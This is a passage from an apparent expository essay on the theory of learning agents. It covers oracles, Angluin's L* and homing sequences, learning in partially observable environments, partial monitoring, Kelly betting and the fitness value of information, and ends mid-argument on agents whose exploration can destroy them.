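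Hutter's cycles don't provide such a limit. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers point out in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* that the agent and the environment in his model each stand still while the other computes, so the agent can't tell whether an observation took a second or a billion years to produce. They propose a model in which both are Moore machines that run in step. They add that Ray Solomonoff's universal method of prediction, which underlies Hutter's theory, is uncomputable in full, but cite later work outlining how a computable universal method is possible if agent and environment share a clock.

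A shared clock puts the agent at a disadvantage, because its latest output keeps acting on the environment while it works on a long calculation. If Moore's box advanced every second according to whichever button the agent was holding down, that button would keep affecting the box while the agent decided which to press next.

Timing information can also help directly. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) sets out to prove that a learner can identify all computable functions, including those with no value for some inputs, if it receives what the paper calls computational observations. In a simple case, the learner sees each value together with the number of steps the environment took to compute it. It can then reject any program that doesn't produce the same value in the same number of steps, so it never has to wait for a program that may not stop.

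### Which oracles would make a universal learner possible?

A learner with an oracle for the halting problem could identify every computable function. Before testing a program on an input, it would ask the oracle whether the program stops on that input, and reject the program if it doesn't. The learner could then go through a list of all programs and guess the first one that fits the answers seen so far.

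An oracle weaker than a halting oracle is enough to identify every computable function in the limit. *Inductive inference and unsolvability* (Adleman and Blum, 1991) showed that this problem is unsolvable without an oracle but strictly easier than the halting problem. *Omniscient Oracles*, a section of a textbook on learning, states their exact characterisation, that an oracle makes a universal learner possible if and only if it is "high". By the usual definition, an oracle is high if deciding which machines with this oracle stop is at least as hard as deciding which machines with a halting oracle stop.

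The logician Donald Martin had shown that the high oracles are exactly those that let a machine compute some function g that eventually overtakes every computable function, as the busy beaver function does. The learner can use g(x) as its time limit on input x. This works for every computable environment because the time a correct program takes on x is itself a computable function of x, so it is below g(x) for all but finitely many inputs.

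To deal with the exceptions, the learner gives each program an allowance of k extra steps. It lists all pairs of a program and an allowance, and rejects a pair if the program fails to produce some value f(x) within g(x) + k steps. A correct program passes every test if its allowance is large enough, and an incorrect program eventually fails one whatever its allowance. The learner always guesses the program in the first pair it hasn't rejected, so it eventually settles on a correct one. Proving the converse, that every oracle which makes a universal learner possible is high, is much harder.

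So a universal learner needs much less than the answers to all halting questions, but it still needs something uncomputable. Nobody knows of a physical source for it, and an agent that found one would have the usual difficulty checking that it was real.

### Where do the guesses come from?

In *Agency and the physics of numbers*, John Myers and Hadi Madjid argue that evidence never determines its own explanation. They rely on a theorem about quantum mechanics that they had proved elsewhere. In this theorem, the evidence is the probabilities of experimental results, and an explanation is the wave functions and operators from which a physicist would calculate them. Uncountably many inequivalent explanations fit any given probabilities exactly. Moore's agent has only a finite record, but by this theorem even an agent that knew the exact probabilities could not deduce the explanation from them.

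Myers and Madjid conclude that physics depends on agents who guess and then test their guesses. In their everyday example, someone turns a magazine page with their eyes shut and then blinks. The first glimpse seems to show a tiger, but after two or three more the picture settles into a woman sitting on a couch.

Myers and Madjid's oracle writes these guesses as symbols on the agent's tape, and they decline to speculate about how it works. They call it a loose adaptation of Turing's oracle. It is very loose, because Turing's oracle gives correct answers, while theirs supplies conjectures that may be wrong. Their oracle also has a different role from nature in Abbott's comparison, where nature provides the results that test a guess rather than the guess itself.

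Their theorem supports the claim that an agent has to guess, but not the claim that guesses must come from beyond computation. Gold's learner also goes beyond its evidence, but it follows a fixed, computable rule, which is to take the first program on the list that fits. For many classes of environment, this rule leads to a correct guess. Someone has to choose the order of the list, because the evidence doesn't determine it. A different order may lead to different guesses along the way, but any order that includes a correct program will work in the end. An outside source of good guesses could make learning faster, but the argument gives no reason to expect its guesses to be good.

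### Learning a machine by asking questions

Listing every possible machine takes far too long, even for small boxes. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), the computer scientist Dana Angluin described a much faster method, called L*. The learner can ask two kinds of question:

- A membership query is about one sequence of presses. Starting from a reset, is the lamp on at the end of the sequence?
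- An equivalence query is about a complete hypothesis. Is this table correct? If it isn't, a teacher who knows the box supplies a counterexample, which is a sequence for which the table gives the wrong result.

*Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (2025), which describes a later version of L*, traces the method to a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode. Two sequences of presses count as leading to the same state if no further presses can distinguish them. The learner can't try all further presses, so it treats states as the same until it finds a test that tells them apart.

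Moore's four-state box shows how this works. Suppose a reset always returns it to A, but the learner doesn't know the table.

1. The learner finds that the lamp is off at the start, on after left, and off after right, left-left and left-right. It proposes a table with two states, "off" and "on". In this table, left turns the lamp on, right leaves it off, and any press turns it off again once it is on. The teacher gives the counterexample right-right, after which the real lamp is on.
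2. The learner now adds a test to each sequence: what happens after one more press of the right button? This separates the state after right (C) from the starting state (A). The new table has three states. It predicts that the lamp will be on after three presses of left, and the teacher replies that it will be off.
3. The learner adds a second test, one more press of the left button. This separates the state after left-left (B) from the starting state. The new table has four states, and the teacher confirms it.

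At the end, the learner has these results for the four states:

| Presses after reset | Lamp | Lamp after one more right | Lamp after one more left | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | on | A |
| left | on | off | off | D |
| right | off | on | on | C |
| left, left | off | off | off | B |

Each row is different, so these are four different states. To find where each button leads, the learner runs the same tests after one further press and looks for the matching row. For example, the tests after left-right give off, off and off, which matches B's row, so the right button takes D to B.

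The process takes 19 different membership queries and three equivalence queries. The advantage over trying everything grows quickly with the size of the box. For a box with twenty states and two buttons, the learner fills in at most 820 table entries and makes at most 20 equivalence queries, plus a few membership queries to find the useful part of each counterexample. Trying everything would take 275 billion runs. Researchers are still refining such calculations. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) carries one out in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs.

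### Locks and the missing teacher

Nature can answer a membership query if the agent has a reset, since the agent only has to press the buttons and see what happens. But nature doesn't answer equivalence queries, so an agent that proposes a theory finds a counterexample only if it happens to run into one.

A box that works like a combination lock shows how much this matters. Its lamp comes on only after one particular sequence of 20 presses, and after any wrong press it stays off until the next reset. The box needs only 22 states. Unlike the lock discussed earlier, it doesn't jam permanently, so the agent can try as often as it likes. But each wrong sequence rules out only one of 1,048,576 possible codes, so in the worst case the agent needs more than a million tries. Angluin proved that any method that can learn every machine of this kind from membership queries alone will sometimes need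 a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of states.

With a teacher, the same lock is easy. The learner proposes a table in which the lamp never comes on. Every counterexample starts with the code, so the teacher's reply reveals the code. L* is fast partly because the teacher searches for the counterexamples.

An agent without a teacher can test its hypothesis on random sequences. If the hypothesis is wrong for more than one sequence in a hundred, 500 random tests will miss the error less than 1 per cent of the time. So if it passes, the agent can be fairly confident that it is nearly always right for sequences of the kind tested. For the lock, however, the hypothesis "the lamp never comes on" would almost certainly pass, because a random sequence of 20 presses has less than one chance in a million of being the code. That hypothesis would predict almost every result correctly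 but wouldn't help the agent open the lock.

### Learning without a reset

L* needs a reset before every membership query. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire removed this requirement in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1993). A homing sequence is a fixed series of presses after which the agent can tell from the lamp which state the box is in, even though that state may vary from one occasion to the next.

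One press of the left button is a homing sequence for Moore's box. If the lamp goes from off to on, the box is now in D. If it stays off, the box is in A, and if it goes from on to off, the box is in B. An agent can use this in place of a reset by running three copies of L*, one for each result. It presses left and carries out the next query from the copy that matches the result. Then it presses left again and continues with the copy that matches the new result. Each copy's queries always start from the same state, as if the agent had reset the box.

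The agent doesn't know a homing sequence at first, so it has to find one as it learns. It might start with the empty sequence, and so assume that the lamp alone identifies the state. Eventually it will press left with the lamp off and see the lamp come on one time and stay off another. One state can't give both results, so "off" must cover at least two states. The agent adds left to its sequence and starts again. For Moore's box, this one correction is enough. A box with n states needs at most n − 1 such corrections.

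The method requires that the box can get from any state to any other, since otherwise the agent could get stuck in one part of it. Under this condition, Rivest and Schapire's learner finds a correct table with a probability as close to 1 as the agent likes, in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. It still needs a teacher to supply the counterexamples, because a lock can be just as hard to open without a reset. If every wrong press returns the lock to its first position, random presses take about two million steps on average to get through a code of 20 presses.

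Rivest and Schapire found that an agent can learn one class of boxes without a reset or a teacher. In these boxes, no button takes two different states to the same state. A press therefore never destroys information about where the box began, and the agent can always return to an earlier state by pressing the same button enough times. Each state also has as many ways in as ways out, so random presses reach every state reasonably soon, and no state is as hard to reach as the end of a long code. A lamp with a single on-off button is one example. Moore's box is not in this class, because the left button takes both A and C to D. The lock is also excluded, because a wrong press takes every position back to the first.

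## How much must an environment reveal before an agent can learn to act in it?

An agent seldom needs a complete table of its environment. A driver doesn't have to know how a gearbox works, only what happens when the lever moves. But a real agent's observations may be wrong, a difficulty that Moore's boxes leave out. Abbott wrote that nature "reveals itself reluctantly", and research on acting under partial information offers several ways to measure how much an environment reveals.

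### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds chance and rewards to Moore's box. At every step the environment is in one of finitely many hidden states. The agent gets an observation, whose probabilities depend on the state, and chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent also receives rewards, and it looks for a policy (a rule for choosing each action from the history so far) that earns as much as possible on average over a number of steps called the horizon. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, a robot observes whether it is in a corridor or at a T-junction, but its sensors are sometimes wrong. The simplest approach is to treat each observation as the state, but the survey notes that a common learning method can then oscillate instead of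 settling down.

In a well-known example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent can listen as often as it likes, and each time it has a 0.85 probability of hearing the tiger behind the door it is actually behind. The agent's belief state is the probability it should give to each hidden state after everything it has done and observed.

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side and hears the tiger on the left. It multiplies each probability by the chance of that report, which gives 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for left and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for right. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.85 and 0.15. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the products are 0.7225 and 0.0225, and the new probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.03. If it had instead heard the tiger on the right the second time, both probabilities would have returned to 0.5.

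In general, if the agent has belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new belief in state s is

b′(s) = O(o | s) · Σᵣ b(r) · T(s | r, a) / N

Here T(s | r, a) is the probability that action a leads from state r to state s, O(o | s) is the probability of observing o in state s, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so in the example the sum is b(s).

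The agent can now weigh the value of listening. Suppose that each report costs 1 point, the treasure is worth 10 and meeting the tiger costs 100:

| Reports so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Average points for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| left, left, left | 0.995 | 9.4 |

The best policy is to listen until one door is three reports ahead. A third report is worth the points lost by listening, even though it may disagree with the others, but a fourth isn't, because even certainty would add only 0.6 points. The agent only has to remember how many more reports it has heard for one door than for the other. The belief state always contains everything in the history that helps to predict what comes next, so an agent can choose its actions from the belief state alone.

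### Planning with a known model

If an agent can see the state, it can plan easily by working out the best action for each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the beginning. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes two obstacles to doing the same when the state is hidden. The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of beliefs, which the agent could use instead, grows exponentially with the number of states. Even if the agent rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, there are roughly 20 million possible beliefs over 20 states and 40 trillion over 100 states.

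Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. It is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists expect such problems to take exponential time. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) report in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that later work extended this hardness result to policies that only have to come within a fixed distance of the best.

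Hidden information can make planning hard even when an agent has nothing left to learn about the model of its environment. In one example, an agent has to set fifty switches, one after another. Before it starts, the environment secretly picks one of 200 inspectors, each of whom will approve if at least one of three particular switches is in the position they want. The agent knows what every inspector wants, but not which one was picked. If it knew, it would need to set only one switch correctly. Because it doesn't, it can be certain of approval only if it finds a setting that satisfies all 200 inspectors. This is the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient algorithm.

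The problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy earns at least a given amount, even if rewards count for less the later they come. With such discounting, though, a computer can find the best possible total as accurately as anyone likes by ignoring steps far enough in the future. If each step's reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before, everything after the first 2,000 steps adds up to less than a millionth of one step's reward. Only the exact comparison can't always be computed, as with the digits of a mass in the collider.

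### Learning an unknown model

Planning a way through the combination lock of the previous section is trivial for an agent that knows the code, but learning the code is hard. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with only two hidden states at each step, one for an agent that has made no mistakes so far and one for an agent that has. Both states give the same observations until the last step, so the number of attempts needed to learn the code again grows exponentially with the number of steps.

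The lock and the inspectors show that the two difficulties are separate. More trials would help an agent with the lock, but more computing power would not. With the inspectors, more computing power would help, while more trials would do little for an agent that already knows what every inspector wants.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

The lock is hard to learn because its observations say nothing about the hidden state. Liu and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition on the observation matrix, which lists the probability of each observation in each state. For the tiger it is

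| | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hears left | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Agent hears right | 0.15 | 0.85 |

An environment with S hidden states is α-weakly revealing if the S-th largest singular value of this matrix is at least α at every step, for some α above zero. When there are at least as many observations as states, this means that

‖O x‖ ≥ α ‖x‖

for every vector x with one entry per state, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. We can take x to be the difference between two beliefs. The condition then requires that the observations the two beliefs predict differ by at least α times as much as the beliefs themselves.

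For the tiger, α is 0.7. Suppose one agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the tiger being on the left and another gives 0.4. The first expects to hear the tiger on the left with probability 0.78 and the second with probability 0.43, so a gap of 0.5 between their beliefs becomes a gap of 0.35 between their predictions. For a listener who is right with probability p, α is the absolute value of 2p − 1. It is 1 for a perfect listener and 0 for one who guesses. It is also 1 for a listener who is always wrong, since an agent can reverse every report.

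An environment can reveal too little even if every pair of states looks different. Suppose a lamp is always on in state A, always off in state B, and on half the time in state C. Any two of these states are easy to tell apart after a few observations. But an agent that is equally likely to be in A or B will see the lamp on with probability one half, as it would in C, so α is 0.

Liu and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to act well in any weakly revealing environment with a fairly simple procedure:

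1. Keep every model that explains the record so far almost as well as the best one does.
2. Among these, choose the model that promises the highest reward, and follow its best policy for one whole attempt.
3. Add the result to the record and start again.

The agent does well if the chosen model is right about the reward, and otherwise the attempt produces evidence against the model. The number of attempts needed to come within ε of the best policy is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/α, the horizon, and the numbers of states, actions and observations. The agent's regret, the total reward it has lost compared with the best policy, grows as the square root of the number of attempts. The average loss per attempt after 10,000 attempts is therefore about a tenth of what it was after 100.

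Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* that the number of attempts must grow at least as 1/α² in the worst case, which matches the best known method. Halving α therefore quadruples the number of attempts, just as halving the error did with the biased coin. If the listener's accuracy drops from 85 to 51 per cent, α falls from 0.7 to 0.02, and 1/α² rises from about 2 to 2,500. The exact dependence on the number of states is still unknown. *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) extends an earlier lower bound, which grows as 1/α, to environments with a quantum memory, because these include ordinary POMDPs as a special case.

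### When one observation isn't enough

In Moore's four-state box, the lamp is off in three of the states, so a single observation isn't enough to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues define an m-step version of their condition for such cases. This version uses a larger matrix that lists the probability of every sequence of m observations for each starting state and each choice of the m − 1 actions in between.

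Moore's box satisfies this condition with m = 2 and α of about 0.77, even though no experiment can show that a single box began in state A. The condition is about what an agent could observe over many visits to a state, pressing left on some and right on others. The combined results of the two presses differ for each of the four states, and no mixture of some states gives the same results as a mixture of the others.

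The extra steps increase the number of attempts the agent needs. Liu and colleagues' method for this case follows a promising policy up to some point, then acts at random to find out where the policy had led. The number of attempts it needs is polynomial in Aᵐ, and they prove that some environments require on the order of Aᵐ⁻¹. With ten actions (A = 10) and m = 5, that is about 10,000 attempts to find the informative sequence.

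Regret also grows faster when m is 2 or more. Chen and colleagues proved that any method whose regret is polynomial in the other quantities must then have regret of at least order T²ᐟ³ after T attempts, compared with √T for m = 1. When a single observation is informative, the agent learns something even while following the most rewarding policy, but when only particular actions reveal the state, it may have to give up some reward to take them.

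### Forgetting where one started

Liu and colleagues limit the number of attempts but not the computing time, because their agent still has to solve a planning problem at every round. Golowich and colleagues showed that informative observations make planning easier too. They call an environment γ-observable if

‖O b − O b′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

for all beliefs b and b′, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Apart from the measure of distance, this is close to the condition with α, and for the tiger γ is also 0.7. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a γ of 1/2. The condition places no restriction on how the state changes. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an engineer can often add better sensors but can't usually change how a system behaves.

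Observability helps because an agent's initial belief matters less as observations accumulate. If one listener is undecided and another is 90 per cent sure that the tiger is on the right, five reports in a row from the left make them 99.98 and 99.85 per cent sure that it is on the left. Golowich and colleagues proved that after t steps, a belief that began with all states equally likely differs from the correct belief by at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ, on average over the possible observations. An agent can therefore act nearly optimally using only its most recent actions and observations.

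This allows them to find a policy within ε of the best in time

H · (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

where O and A are now the numbers of observations and actions and C is a constant. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial. A typical example is n to the power log₂ n, which for n = 1,000 is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Neither is practical, so the result matters mainly for what it shows about how the difficulty grows. A faster general method is unlikely. Under a standard assumption about how long satisfiability takes, Golowich and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method exists, even if γ is constant. They also showed that planning can still take close to exponential time if only pairs of states, and not mixtures, have to look different.

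An agent that doesn't know the model can use the same idea. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, treat the agent's last few actions and observations as if they were the state. The agent must then explore every hidden state without seeing any of them. It finds a small set of policies whose observation frequencies can be combined to give those of any other policy. By following these policies in turn, it reaches every state that some policy can reach reasonably often. Both the computing time and the number of attempts are quasi-polynomial. They left open whether a method this fast could need only polynomially many attempts.

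### Guessing the state

Dobson and colleagues recently replaced observability with a weaker condition. An environment is ρ-decodable if someone who sees only the current observation can guess the state, possibly by tossing a coin, and be right with probability at least ρ whatever the state is. For the tiger, the best strategy is to believe the report, so ρ is 0.85. For the lamp with states A, B and C, the agent can toss a coin to choose between A and C when the lamp is on, and between B and C when it is off. Its guess is right half the time in every state, so ρ is 0.5, although γ is 0.

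If an agent makes ten such guesses in a row, the chance that they are all wrong is less than 1 in 1,000. The agent could forget everything before its last correct guess if it knew when that was. It doesn't, but it can keep a probability for each of the last few steps, which is enough to plan with. The computing time is again quasi-polynomial, with an exponent that grows as 1/ρ. Every γ-observable environment is decodable, with ρ at least a constant times γ², so the older result follows from the new one.

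The new condition is also easier to check. A computer can find the best ρ quickly by linear programming, whereas Dobson and colleagues proved that finding the best γ is NP-hard. Unlike observability, the new condition can hold when there are more states than observations, but ρ is never more than the number of observations divided by the number of states. An on-off lamp with 100 hidden states, for example, has a ρ of at most 0.02.

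Decodability helps with planning but not with learning. The lock with two hidden states meets the condition with a ρ of at least 0.5, because the agent can guess whether it has made a mistake by tossing a coin, even though the toss gives it no information. The condition makes sense for planning, since beliefs about two states are easy to track, but the agent still needs exponentially many attempts to learn the code.

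### Other ways to get at the hidden state

Sometimes an agent can see the hidden state while it is learning, for instance in a simulator, but not afterwards. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, consider environments in which the last L observations and actions determine the state. If there are A possible actions, learning without access to the state can take on the order of Aᴸ samples, while a known method that uses the state needs only polynomially many.

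A common way to use this access is to train an expert that sees the state, then train an agent to imitate it from observations alone. This method fails in the tiger problem because an expert that sees the tiger opens the other door at once, so its imitator never learns to listen. Song and colleagues compared imitation with trial-and-error learning on three simulated walking tasks, where the observations are informative enough that imitation could work. Imitation did worse relative to trial and error as they added random noise to the motors. Training the expert with some extra noise could make it a better model to imitate.

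Another way is to let the agent choose to measure the hidden part of the state. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) shows that if the agent has this choice, and its reward depends only on the part it can already see, the environment satisfies the two-step revealing condition with α equal to 1. The agent can then learn from polynomially many samples, setting aside any harm the measurements do.

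Most of these guarantees also assume that the agent can start again after each attempt. In *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) study a single long run without resets. They show when a model that fits the record well must also have nearly the right probabilities, though it may label the states differently. In their main case, the observations have to be weakly revealing, the agent has to keep trying every action, and the environment has to keep returning to every state. They also assume that no action completely erases a distinction between states, the way the left button does in Moore's box, but they show how to relax this last assumption. Their results also cover some environments with more states than observations.

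Revealing observations may not be enough for an observer who can only read another agent's records. *Revealing After Overwriting* (2026) constructs two environments with at most four hidden states at each step. One policy earns 1/4 on average in the first environment and 3/4 in the second. The observer knows both models and how the other agent chose its actions, but can still need exponentially many records to estimate what the policy would earn, even though several measures of how much the observations reveal stay within fixed limits. An agent that could run the policy itself would find the answer in a few dozen attempts, so how much an environment reveals depends on who chooses the actions.

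### When the agent never sees its loss

Most of these methods rely on the agent observing its rewards, but many real agents don't observe theirs. For example, someone who sends a letter each day by one of two couriers may never hear whether it arrived. Partial monitoring is the study of such problems. In each round the agent chooses an action and the environment chooses an outcome. One table gives the agent's loss for each combination of action and outcome, and another gives what it observes. The agent knows both tables but sees only the observation, from which it may learn little or nothing about the loss. Its regret is its total loss minus what it would have lost by taking the best single action in every round.

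Suppose an agent sends one letter a day using either of two couriers. One delivers everything and the other loses half its letters, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It observes nothing, so it behaves the same way in both cases. Whichever courier it picks for a letter is the bad one in one of the two cases, so in at least one case the bad courier gets an average of at least T/2 letters over T days and loses an average of at least T/4. The regret therefore grows in proportion to T whatever strategy the agent uses. Researchers call such games hopeless.

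The agent does better if it can spend a day finding out which courier would have delivered, without sending a letter. If it does this n times, it loses n days and learns the couriers' reliability to within about 1/√n. If the couriers are nearly equal, it may then choose the wrong one and lose about 1/√n letters a day, or T/√n over T days. The two losses are about equal when n is about T²ᐟ³, so the regret is also of order T²ᐟ³. Over a million days, the agent should spend about 10,000 of them checking.

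Every finite game belongs to one of four classes:

| Class | Regret grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One courier is never worse than the other |
| Easy | √T | The agent always hears whether its letter arrived |
| Hard | T²ᐟ³ | The agent has to give up a day to check |
| Hopeless | T | The agent never hears anything |

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proved this for games with two outcomes, except for some special cases, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for games in which an adversary chooses the outcomes. According to *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025), a game is easy if the agent can compare two actions using only feedback from actions that are at least as good. It is hard if the agent needs feedback from worse actions, and hopeless if no feedback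 allows the comparison.

The gaps between the classes disappear in games with infinitely many outcomes. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (2022) shows that for any power between 1/2 and 1, there is such a game whose regret grows roughly as that power of T.

### A number for reluctance

A small α shows that something is hidden but not whether it matters to the agent, which is a drawback of using 1/α to measure how much an environment hides. Suppose someone tosses a coin in a locked room before the agent meets the tiger, and the result never affects anything. The coin doubles the number of hidden states, and no observation distinguishes heads from tails, so α falls from 0.7 to 0 even though the agent's task is exactly as easy as before.

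Partial monitoring avoids this by counting only observations that help the agent compare its actions. We can extend this idea by measuring reluctance as the number of trials an agent needs before its policy comes within ε of the best. That number is modest for the tiger with unknown hearing accuracy, grows exponentially with the length of the code for the lock, and is infinite for the silent couriers if ε is small. Reluctance on this measure depends on the agent's goal as well as the environment, since an agent that didn't care whether its letters arrived would get all the information it needed from the silent couriers.

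## What does a question cost, and what if it cannot be taken back?

Counting trials leaves out the resources each one uses and the harm it can do. A single question can take years, as with the collider. It can also use up energy that the agent needs to stay alive, or do damage that no later action will repair.

### Energy and evolution

Abbott writes that a computation, as theorists traditionally think of it, "runs for free", while a real computation needs energy. In *Emergence Explained*, Abbott complains of computer science's "self-imposed exile to a world of free energy". He distinguishes things that last without a supply of energy, such as crystals, from things that last only while they can extract energy from their surroundings. A real-world agent is the second kind of thing, with a program inside it. Abbott argues that if a mutation helps the agent extract more information from its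 environment, the agent will be more likely to survive and reproduce. The need for energy therefore drives evolution towards more powerful information processing.

Abbott doesn't estimate how much any piece of information is worth to an agent. Kelly (1956) had worked this out for a gambler fifty years earlier, in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. The gambler bets at even odds on baseball games between equally matched teams, and a private wire sends him each result before the betting closes. If the wire is always right, he should bet everything each time, which doubles his money.

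If the wire is right only 90 per cent of the time, betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but the average comes from a few lucky cases. A gambler who bets everything each time has an 88 per cent chance of being broke after 20 games. Kelly showed that the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he bets 80 per cent of it each time. A win then multiplies his capital by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2. Over ten typical games, with nine wins and one loss, his capital grows about 40-fold, which is 5.3 doublings, or 0.53 per game.

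The number 0.53 is also the amount of information, in bits, that the wire carries about each game. Before the message arrives, the gambler is uncertain by one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Afterwards, he is still uncertain by 0.47 bits. If the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q, the difference is

1 + q log₂ q + p log₂ p

Kelly proved that this is the highest growth rate the gambler can achieve, in doublings per game.

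### What a cue is worth to a plant

*The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) applies the same reasoning to evolution. One of its examples is a desert plant that lives for a single year. If all the plant's seeds germinate in a drought, the whole line dies out, so some seeds wait in the ground for a later year. The plant would waste fewer seeds if they responded to a cue that helped predict droughts.

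In a simple version of their model, wet and dry years are equally likely, and each seed develops into a form that suits one or the other. Seeds with the wrong form die. Without a cue, the best strategy is for half the seeds to take each form, so that half survive every year. In another case, every seed can detect the same cue, which is right 90 per cent of the time. If all the seeds follow it, the line dies out the first time the cue is wrong. The line grows fastest in the long run if 90 per cent follow the cue and 10 per cent do the opposite.

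The line that uses the cue has 1.8 times as many survivors as a line that ignores it in nine years out of ten, and a fifth as many in the tenth. These ratios are the same as the gambler's, so the cue adds 0.53 bits of growth per generation. After ten typical years, the line that uses the cue has about 40 times as many descendants. This ratio doesn't depend on how many offspring each survivor leaves.

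Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues define the value of a cue as the greatest loss of fitness at which natural selection would still favor the ability to use it. In the example, a plant would benefit on balance as long as sensing the cue reduced its number of offspring by less than about 31 per cent.

In this kind of model, a cue's value can't exceed the information it carries, and it can be much lower. The value stays at 0.53 bits as long as a seed with the wrong form leaves at most a ninth as many offspring as one with the right form. But if the right form leaves three offspring and the wrong form leaves two, the best strategy is for every seed to follow the cue, and the value drops to 0.20 bits. After ten years the line then has only about four times as many descendants as it would without the cue, and a sensor is worth having only if it reduces the number of offspring by less than 13 per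 cent. If both forms do equally well, the cue is worthless, though it still carries 0.53 bits about the weather. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues make the same point with the time of sunrise on Mars, which contains as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth but is of little use to life on Earth.

In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert built this distinction into a definition that counts information as semantic only if a system needs it to keep existing. Their test imagines scrambling the connection between what the system has registered and its environment, while changing nothing else. If a bacterium would then starve sooner, the information was semantic. *The Physics of Life* (2025) treats the value of a cue for growth as a special kind of semantic information. The two measures can still differ, because a cue may help an organism leave more offspring without helping it stay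 alive.

### Does it always pay to learn more?

The upper limit applies only when all the seeds detect the same cue. Suppose instead that each seed follows its own sensor, which is right 90 per cent of the time independently of the others. Then 90 per cent of the seeds have the right form every year, and the line grows 1.8 times as fast as one without sensors. This is a gain of 0.85 bits per generation, although each sensor provides only 0.53 bits. Errors do less harm here because they kill a tenth of the seeds every year, whereas errors in a shared cue kill nine tenths of them in one year out of ten.

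*Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) showed more generally that a signal each organism senses for itself is always worth more, on average, than the information it carries. Abbott's swimming bacteria sense their surroundings individually, so the limit for shared cues doesn't apply to them. But a sensor still can't be worth more than a perfect cue, which adds one bit in the plant example.

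Costs are a more serious problem for Abbott's argument. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* starts from an earlier result that free information never makes an organism worse off if it uses the information optimally. But real information has a cost, and when a model includes that cost, an organism may do better without the information.

*The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* models competition between two kinds of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage can kill its host and release new viruses, or lie dormant inside it. One kind follows a fixed strategy, while the other gathers information and adapts. If both kinds release 15 new viruses from each cell they kill, the fixed-strategy phages disappear. But if gathering information reduces the number of viruses the adaptive phages release per cell to about 12, they disappear instead.

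Abbott partly allows for this in a footnote, where he writes that evolution will produce intelligence whenever more intelligence gives better access to energy. His argument is sound with that condition, but it no longer implies a general trend. A sensor that reduces a plant's offspring by 20 per cent will spread where the wrong form is fatal, but die out where the wrong form only means leaving two offspring instead of three.

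### Questions that can destroy the agent

A line of plants that hedges its bets survives a wrong cue because some seeds always do the opposite of what the cue suggests. A single agent can't hedge this way. One wrong try at the jamming lock ends its chance of opening the lock, and other experiments could destroy the agent.

Much of the theory of learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, as Rivest and Schapire did for their boxes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without that assumption. They considered all environments whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy, and the environment is never reset. At each step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less.

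An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments, the gap between its expected future reward and the best any agent could expect from the same position shrinks to zero with probability one. This standard is lenient in that an agent that has fallen into a pit with no way out still meets it, since no agent could do better from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a theoretical agent that meets the standard, called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

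Cohen and colleagues proved that any such agent will, with probability one, either be destroyed or lose all access to the means of its destruction. The proof depends on what the agent can't rule out. One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent isn't allowed to leave it unsettled:

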